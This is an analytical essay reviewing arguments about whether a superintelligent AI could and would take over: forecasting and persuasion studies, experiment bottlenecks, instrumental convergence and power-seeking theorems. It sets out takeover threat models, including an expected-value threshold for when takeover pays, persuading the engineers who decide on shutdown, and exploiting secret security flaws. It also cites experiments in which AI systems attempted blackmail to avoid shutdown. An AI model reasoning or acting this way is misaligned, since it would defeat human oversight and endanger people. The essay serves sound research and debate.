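Even a very intelligent machine can be much better than people only at tasks with headroom, which is room to improve on the best human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child can already force a draw against anyone. Grace suggests that fork design has very little, because existing forks are perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be. Some difficult tasks have little headroom too. For example, the weather is chaotic, so an AI probably won't be able to forecast it much further ahead than people can.

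Grace expects much more room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. We can hold only a few digits in our heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat us at arithmetic. She also expects it where thinking is the main source of delay, and in contests, where a small lead can be enough to win. But if everyone has access to the same improvement, the results of a contest may not change. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with much the same verdicts as before. Overall, she guesses there is a lot of room for improvement in the areas that matter, but says this isn't obvious.

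The researchers who replied to her say that the argument requires headroom only at taking over the world, not at most tasks, and they are confident that AI will be better at this than people will be at preventing it. They are right about what the argument requires, but claiming that there is enough headroom at taking over the world just restates the decisiveness premise, so it can't support that premise. It's more informative to look at particular skills that a takeover would probably require, such as predicting events and persuading people, and researchers have recently compared AI systems with expert humans at both.

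### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is far too little to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been 1.25 points that spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap had grown before that. It was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, and it was wider in the first half of 2025 than it had been in 2024.

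When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals still came ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a team's performance depends heavily on which bots are in it.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a reason to be impressed, but the scores support his change of mind.

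It is harder to tell from a tie with the best humans how much room for improvement remains. The bots may go on to far surpass the professionals, as chess programs did, or both may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict. Scores can't easily settle this because forecasting has no absolute scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. If the bots pull well ahead over the next few years, we will know there was room to improve. If they stay level with the professionals while improving at everything else, that will be some evidence that there wasn't much.

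These contests also leave out most of what a strategist does. The bots predict events they have no part in, whereas an AI trying to gain power would have to predict how people would respond to its own moves. Being able to predict an event also doesn't mean being able to change it. Someone who knows an election result in advance can make money by betting on it, but they still have only one vote. The professionals whom the bots have now caught up with have had this ability for years without becoming especially powerful.

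### Persuasion

An AI that can't act in the physical world needs people to act for it, so persuasion is an obvious way for it to turn intelligence into power. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments involving almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

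The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the humans did, and no individual human beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

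The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The more factual claims a conversation contained, the more persuasive it tended to be, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the AI used the same sort of material as the debaters, rather than a new kind of argument that people can't resist. At full speed and length, it used about three times as much of that material as it did when slowed down.

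This partly supports the decisiveness premise, because a machine with no deeper insight than a champion debater can still beat one on throughput alone, and machines have plenty of throughput. But people can absorb only so much text, which may limit this advantage.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI and the fundraisers no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

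Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit and talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion changed opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21.

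The obvious explanation is that a chatbot can't persuade people about something they never discuss with it. The experiment is good evidence that a covert campaign of this kind would achieve little on a subject most people rarely raise. It didn't test an AI that can bring up the subject itself, contact people at any time or choose whom to approach.

Attempts to use AI in politics have run into a similar problem. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied. It also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above two on a six-point scale for how widely they spread.

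Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and evidence about advertisements may not apply to conversations. We also shouldn't expect to hear much about secret operations that succeeded.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that process. An AI that wanted power could use either, and could also offer people money. We can learn very little from experiments on policy arguments about how well deception or money would work.

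Even if AI becomes very influential, somebody else might control its influence. In all of these experiments, the AI argued for whatever the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that the power could go to the campaigns, companies and governments that use the best systems, or to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. To gain power this way, an AI would have to pursue aims of its own without its operators noticing or stopping it.

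An AI might not need to persuade the public. The people who matter most to its prospects are those who test it and decide whether to keep it running. They already spend their working days reading what it writes, so the difficulty of getting voters to answer a text message is no protection. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger, but their participants were strangers with no particular stake in the policies they discussed. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a suspicious system would have a lot at stake and could ask a colleague.

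## What thinking cannot replace

An AI that outthinks everyone may still have to wait for cells to grow or for a factory to deliver a part. Critics of the decisiveness premise argue that outcomes depend on experiments, access and physical resources as well as intelligence, and that greater intelligence alone can't make up for a lack of the other three.

Suppose a project takes a hundred days, and people spend ninety of them thinking and ten waiting for results. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two hours but still wait ten days, so it would complete the project about 9.9 times as fast. Thinking a million times faster would save only about two more hours, and the overall speedup would always stay below ten because the wait would still take ten days.

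The speedup depends heavily on how much of the project's time is spent waiting. If half of it is, thinking a thousand times faster doesn't quite double the project's speed. If only 1% is, the machine finishes the project 91 times as fast.

Critics mostly have in mind stories in which an AI becomes unstoppable within days. Yudkowsky (2013) sketched one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI improves itself until it can work out the structures of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories. The laboratory work takes days if everything works the first time, but three months if the AI needs thirty rounds of trial and error. Each round would feel like 82 years to a mind running at ten thousand times human speed. AI systems have since become very good at predicting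 protein structures, but biologists still have to make the proteins to find out whether they work.

### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put numbers on this limit. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer, in an industry where tests are unusually slow. He divides an agent's impact among intelligence, knowledge and control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Intelligence only has an effect in combination with the other two, so a genius who can't act achieves nothing. But control can have a large effect by itself, since autocrats of ordinary ability have done enormous harm with the armies and police forces they inherited.

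The mathematical part of the model is about discovery. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, a share r of which are productive. With probability b it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random, in which case it finds a productive one with probability r. Its overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore b + (1 − b)r. Luuk treats b as the agent's intelligence. Testing a hypothesis takes the same time whoever picked it, so we can find the smarter agent's speedup by dividing its chance by the other agent's. With b = 0.9 for the smarter agent and b = 0.1 for the ordinary one, the results are:

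| Share of productive hypotheses (r) | Chance per test, b = 0.9 | Chance per test, b = 0.1 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |

When half the hypotheses are productive, a random pick succeeds half the time, so picking carefully can at most double the speed. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speedup rises towards a limit of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

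Luuk also simulated agents searching among a hundred hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most of the six scenarios added useless hypotheses to the pool. On average over a hundred runs of each scenario, the smarter agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times faster than the ordinary one. It finished up to 82 times faster than an agent that picked almost entirely at random. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis took 9.4 units of time in a digital setting, where each test took one unit, and 902 in a physical setting, where each test took a hundred.

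That last contrast sounds like a finding, but most of it is an assumption. The perfect chooser ran about nine tests in both settings, and Luuk had made each physical test a hundred times slower. (The hypotheses also interacted more in the physical setting, so the two differ in more than test time.)

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a very fast takeover. If productive hypotheses are common, intelligence makes little difference. If they are rare, it makes a large difference, but in the physical sciences each test is then likely to be slow. This is a reasonable objection to a takeover within days, but a weaker one to the decisiveness premise, which is about who wins rather than how soon. In one pair of scenarios, adding useless hypotheses raised the smarter agent's time from 12 units to 13 and the ordinary agent's from 22 to 98. A machine that needs a year for what would take people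 nine is slow by the standards of Yudkowsky's story, but it could still end up far ahead of them.

Luuk then added gates, points where the agent must wait for authorization. In the digital setting, these cut the smarter agent's speedup from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that they slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. The gates did slow the smarter agent more proportionally, but they added only about 41 units to its time, compared with 56 to the ordinary agent's, and it still finished first. The simulated agents also could not trick or get around a gate. More generally, Luuk advises governments to pay more attention to what AI systems can know and do than to how intelligent they are.

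### What the model assumes

The ceiling of nine depends on the numbers Luuk chose for the two agents. Since b is a probability, no agent can score above one, but the model does not require an ordinary scientist to score 0.1. If 0.001 were more accurate, the ceiling would be 900.

The definition of intelligence matters more. In the model, intelligence means choosing well from a supplied list of hypotheses, where every test takes a fixed amount of time and gives a yes or a no. Good scientists also think of hypotheses that aren't on the list. Luuk's perfect chooser has to confirm about nine hypotheses because the list contains no shorter route. An agent that thought of a three-step route would finish in about a third of the time, beating an agent that the model treats as unbeatable.

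A smarter agent might also learn more from each test. Finding the one contaminated sample among a thousand takes about five hundred tests on average if you test them one at a time. It takes only ten if you mix half the samples together, test the mixture and keep halving whichever group is contaminated. Luuk replies that more informative tests would save only a constant factor, and that the perfect chooser is already close to the smallest possible number of tests. But with a million samples, halving takes twenty tests instead of half a million, so the factor isn't constant. And that smallest possible number rests on the assumption that each test can confirm only one hypothesis.

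Luuk gives a better answer on running tests in parallel. More laboratories can run more tests at once, but they can't shorten a test that takes a year, and they help little when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A drug's effects after five years take five years to observe, however many patients take it. Thousands of simultaneous experiments also require buildings, staff and money, which an AI may not have.

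Luuk says the model's strongest assumption is that intelligence can't make a test any faster. The simulation leaves out new instruments, which take time to test but may speed up every later experiment once they work. So the model shows, like the hundred-day example, that slow tests set a minimum time for a project, but not how long that minimum is for a machine that can redesign the tests.

### Einstein and the eclipse

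Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's online supplement, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, with two of those hours spent riding a horse to and from the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it only two and a half times faster overall. But they argue that the waiting time isn't fixed, because an intelligent reasoner will notice what is slowing it down and work on that.

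They suggest several ways to do so, most of which Luuk's model leaves out. The reasoner may realize that old observations already contain the answer, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. It may combine several experiments into one, if untangling the results takes less work than running them separately. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one by one, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them. People already behave a little like this when experiments are expensive. The engineers of a space probe spend years getting it right and pack it with instruments they can control from Earth, while programmers, who can test things easily, do so constantly.

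Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and finished $300 million under its $3 billion budget. It is a good example of people removing a bottleneck, but some very able people working hard on its bottlenecks still took thirteen years to finish a project planned for fifteen.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the example of Einstein. They say that eight years passed before anyone tested general relativity on new data, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 and found that its gravity bent their light as predicted. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because they could already tell the theory was right from its explanation of an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. They regard the demand for new observations as a crutch for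 people who are prone to bias and sometimes cheat. They add that a more capable civilization could have found a quicker test, such as comparing clocks on satellites, which takes less than a day.

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, four years before the eclipse. The eight years appear to run from 1911, when he calculated that the Sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. He corrected the figure by thinking, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But until then, one of the best physicists who ever lived had the wrong answer, and anyone who had built something that relied on it would have had problems.

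Mercury's orbit had misled people before. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that another planet must exist, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet even closer to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Both inferences were good, and people needed telescopes to discover which was correct. Perhaps a superintelligence would have known better, but we can't infer from Einstein's success how often it would.

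Luuk responds that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle, in 1964 but knew it existed only when they detected it in 2012. This is partly a matter of definition, because Luuk counts something as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it. An AI that was 95% sure of a theory could act on it without that confirmation. But small doubts add up over a long plan. If a plan has twenty untested steps, each independently 95% likely to work, the whole plan has about a 36% chance of working.

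Yudkowsky and Soares answer this too, by proposing to build things that work whichever theory is true. They mention that engineers programmed the GPS satellites with two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. This is easy enough for one question with two possible answers. With twenty such questions there are about a million combinations of answers, and a design that works for all of them may not exist.

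Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need for data may limit how quickly an AI can act, but say this limit is probably much weaker than people assume. Luuk doesn't deny that better methods can speed up testing, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much faster it can get. The answer surely varies from one technology to another. An AI that could choose among many routes to power would choose one that required little waiting, so it isn't enough for critics to show that some routes are slow.

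### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they trace people's growing power to better tools rather than better brains. AI is one of those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. This assumes, as Grace's point about calculators did, that the AI will do what its users want.

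Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, writes in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that it is easy to confuse intelligence with power. When someone asked him to define intelligence, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized he had defined intelligence as power.

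The same confusion can make the thought experiment seem stronger than it is. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, the decisiveness premise is true by definition, because a vastly more intelligent machine would get its way. But the superiority premise then becomes the claim that somebody could build a machine that gets its way against everyone, which the argument was supposed to show. If intelligence instead means skill at reasoning, the superiority premise is much easier to believe, but the decisiveness premise needs evidence.

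In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain acquired an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outwit the world. People could still lose power, because thousands of cooperating copies of an AI would be more like Britain than like Trevithick, provided that they, and not their owners, kept what they produced.

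In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the problems this causes are obvious. An AI might design an excellent replacement in an afternoon, but people would still have to approve and install it.

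Limits of this kind are strongest for an AI that works through the usual channels. A company that wants to sell a new air traffic system needs permission, but a hostile AI would look for things it could do without permission. Physical delays would hold up both. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits are "(and should be)" external, so they are partly recommending the limits as well as describing them. Their case against a takeover therefore relies on people keeping the limits in place when it would be profitable to remove them.

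They also made two predictions that we can now begin to check. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. This has held so far, since the best bots have only matched professional forecasters, but they caught up quickly. The second was that AI would not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This looks less secure, because the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, though giving a few pence is a very small sacrifice.

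Their view of self-improvement seems to have shifted too. In 2025 they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because of the external limits. In a talk the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called their framework correct unless some discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improving AI as an example. This exception is significant because many people expect a machine like the one in the thought experiment to arrive this way. Narayanan still maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

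### Medicine and software

Waiting takes up much more of the work in some fields than in others. In drug development, according to Luuk, making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to test it on patients. Even if an AI had discovered the drug instantly, the trials would have taken just as long, because they have to follow patients for long enough to see whether they improve.

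Some of the delay could be avoidable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people who call clinical trials a bottleneck tend to stop there. They ask what prevents companies from doing more of the testing on computers, and whether regulators could work differently. Bottlenecks also give people a reason to remove them. Genewein and colleagues observe that many intellectual tasks may still require humans, depending on how far AI advances. Those tasks would then hold back the economy, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

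A drug trial takes years partly because it has to show that the drug is safe and works. Somebody trying to hurt people has much less to prove, so how long medicines take to develop is a poor guide to how long a weapon would take.

In software, an AI may hardly have to wait for results. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI that recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The AI also confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs by itself. An AI can try an attack on its own copy of a program, so each test is quick. Cryptography can involve even less waiting.

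Finding a mathematical weakness in a code takes reasoning and computing, but doesn't require growing cells or following patients. Luuk accepts that the objection about experiments is weakest in purely digital settings like these. An attacker would still need access. The Linux flaws would give full control of a computer only to someone who already has limited access to it, and someone who knows how to break a code can't read a message without first intercepting it. But here most of the waiting falls on the defenders, who have to repair every affected machine or replace a broken code wherever it is in use. An AI that found such a weakness and kept it secret could exploit it until somebody else discovered it and the defenders fixed it.

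## Whether nearly any goal would be dangerous

An AI that could defeat everyone would still need a reason to try. The any-goal premise is that nearly any goal would give it one. Its defenders usually argue that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

### Intelligence in the service of any goal

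The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the examples of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on one island and another whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. He illustrates how little this implies about goals with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act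 on, an AI could be brilliant at planning without being fully rational.

The thesis has some minor exceptions. A very simple system can't hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more important limitation is that the thesis is about which minds are possible and implies little about which ones people will build. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar objection in a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", because no person or group is automatically nice either. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion also required a real chance that AIs would be dangerously nasty, which he found plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose.

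Caplan also agreed that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would use people's atoms for paperclips without hating anyone. If so, a nasty AI could come about by accident. His two answers are consistent only if he thought such an AI was unlikely to exist or would never become much smarter than people.

### Different goals, similar means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. An AI whose goal is to calculate pi will produce more digits if it has more computers, fewer if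 somebody gives it another goal, and none after somebody switches it off.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, but most of them do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything they want. An AI could resist being switched off for a similar reason, without any fear of death.

Bostrom concludes that, in many situations, an AI calculating digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate anything that threatened it. People might be a threat, and they are certainly made of matter it could use. The AI might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would do so immediately.

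Giving the AI a goal that it can finish might not stop it from using more resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be surer that there were 32, then inspect each one, then build better instruments for inspecting them. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would carry on as long as it had nothing better to do. Bostrom adds the condition that the AI must be able to get the extra resources without giving up anything that matters to it. Attacking humanity is unlikely to meet that condition, since an AI that lost might also lose its paperclips.

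Bostrom also allows that an AI may find expanding isn't worth the effort if it has no easy way to gather resources or has rivals of similar power. An AI might even change its own goals, for example by coming to value keeping its promises so that others will trust it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, goes further and argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting one of its goals. But an AI that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it while it still has the old goal, and Bostrom's argument requires only that.

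### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. In a simplified example, a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in the "off" state for good, or enter a room with three places where it could stay forever. If it is patient enough, it will head for whichever of the four states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states. Being off is best in six of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18. If the room had 999 places, it would accept shutdown in only one case in a thousand.

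Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent could expect to collect from there on, averaged over the different rewards it might care about:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is, E stands for the average, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

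They then prove two results. Both assume that the paths open to the agent from state A include a copy of all the paths open to it from state B, apart from the names of the states. The first result is that, for any view about which rewards the agent might have, at least as many ways of reassigning those rewards among the states give A more power than B as give B more power than A. The second is that at least as many reassignments make moving to A more likely to be the best choice as make moving to B more likely to be, provided that no other action leads to the same states. This condition excludes many choices that an agent could later undo.

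These results are about agents that always find the best possible plan. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, acknowledged this assumption in a comment on an earlier version. The model doesn't include a training process or people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem depends on how the states are modelled. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there, so people could make AI safe just by offering it a Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, because any clever machine would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike,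 then counting states doesn't let us predict what a clever machine would do, so we can't infer that it would avoid shutdown merely because shutdown is one state among many.

This is a good objection to the counting argument, but a weaker one to Bostrom's simpler point that a machine can't do much once it is off. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments are some evidence for the worry that AIs would resist shutdown, but they don't support the theorem, because the systems were not calculating optimal plans over a finite map.

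### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that defenders of instrumental convergence move too quickly from what would be useful to have to what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, he writes, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should go to the shop, since developing advanced technology first would delay the milk.

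Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her goals. He gives each way the world could turn out a random score for how much Sia would like it, independent of the other scores. For any two plans, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. But when she has many options, she is more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds that she tends to favor plans that leave less to chance, and choices that preserve her desires or give her more choices later.

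To see why she favors having more choices, suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are ten prizes in all. She takes the first one only if she likes it better than the other nine, so there's a 90% chance she waits. Gallow shows that favoring choices needn't lead her to seek power, or even to protect her own life. Suppose she can choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette after which, if she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random goals tend to favor it. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

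Sia's goals are much stranger than those of a machine that likes paperclips. Her favorite outcome could be a world with a million paperclips, and her least favorite a world with a million and one. People build machines to do or produce particular things, and if an AI wants more of something, resources will usually help. So although Gallow has shown that we can't derive the any-goal premise from complete ignorance about an AI's goals, he hasn't shown that real AI systems would leave resources alone.

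Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does, and somewhat more in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the first. He assumes nothing else about the agent's goals except that it tries to achieve them as well as it can on average.

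Real choices are rarely so simple. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine should rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to be satisfied, rather than having about a 92% chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should make that one more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance of getting it rather than 11%. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power could predict the choices of all agents.

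Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for understanding AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous. It would be more useful for understanding an AI with a good chance of controlling everything.

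### What a takeover costs

Grace uses her own goals to illustrate how hard a takeover would be. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but taking over the universe is "super duper duper expensive and hard". The same is true of almost any human goal. An AI might find a takeover much easier than she would, but she asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable idea becomes obviously the best plan.

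Suppose an AI has a goal that it will either achieve or not. If it cooperates with people, it has a 90% chance of achieving the goal. If it tries to take over, it has a 99% chance if the takeover succeeds and no chance if it fails. Trying to take over is therefore better than cooperating only if the takeover has more than about a 91% chance of success (0.90 / 0.99), so the AI should cooperate even if that chance is 90%.

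| Chance of achieving the goal by cooperating | Chance after a successful takeover | Takeover pays only if it succeeds with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The better an AI can do by cooperating, the surer it must be of winning before a takeover is worth attempting. An AI that can already achieve its goal 99% of the time by cooperating gains less than one percentage point from ruling the world, and shouldn't accept even a 1% risk of defeat to get it. This is why the any-goal premise relies on the decisiveness premise. If the AI is bound to win, it has no risk to weigh against the gain, so even the AI counting its 32 paperclips has a reason to take over, but if it might well lose, many goals give it a reason to cooperate. Anyone who doubts that intelligence guarantees victory should therefore also doubt that nearly any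 goal is dangerous.

Some goals give an AI more reason to attempt a takeover than others. If people would never willingly help with a goal, for example because it involves dismantling the Earth, an AI gains little by cooperating. If cooperating gives it a 10% chance of achieving its goal, it should attempt a takeover that has an 11% chance of success. Goals without an upper limit also favor takeover. Suppose an AI values every paperclip equally and expects to make a million by cooperating or a billion by successfully taking over. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above one in a thousand. Bostrom's examples of calculating pi and making paperclips are mostly goals of this kind, so they are poor guides to what an AI with a more ordinary goal would do.

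The threshold also depends on the penalty for failure. If an AI in the first example still had an even chance of achieving its goal after a failed takeover, its threshold would fall from 0.91 to about 0.82. Arbel and colleagues find instrumental convergence encouraging because an AI that needs resources for almost any goal has something to lose, so courts could deter it by threatening to take its resources away. That works only while the AI expects the courts to win. An AI that cooperates because its chances of winning are poor may stop when they improve, so its good behavior today is weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

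Whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on its own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. An overconfident AI might try even if it was bound to fail, and people could still die in the attempt.

Goals with a deadline may be safer. Grace observes that someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time making money to invest in playing better. She thinks an AI would need long-term goals to have a reason to take over the universe, and that companies have little reason to train an AI to care about events a hundred years away, since people rarely plan that far ahead. But a deadline gives less protection the faster the AI can act. A week is very little time for a person trying to seize power, but MIRI's fast-thinking scientists could do almost two centuries of thinking in it. They would still have to wait for deliveries and experiments, so a deadline would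 mainly protect people from plans that involve a lot of waiting.

### An AI that wants people to stay in control

In all of these calculations, the AI treats people only as a help or a hindrance. Thorstad points out that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support the prediction of catastrophe, he argues, one would have to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, not just that they would seek some power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that an AI might want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

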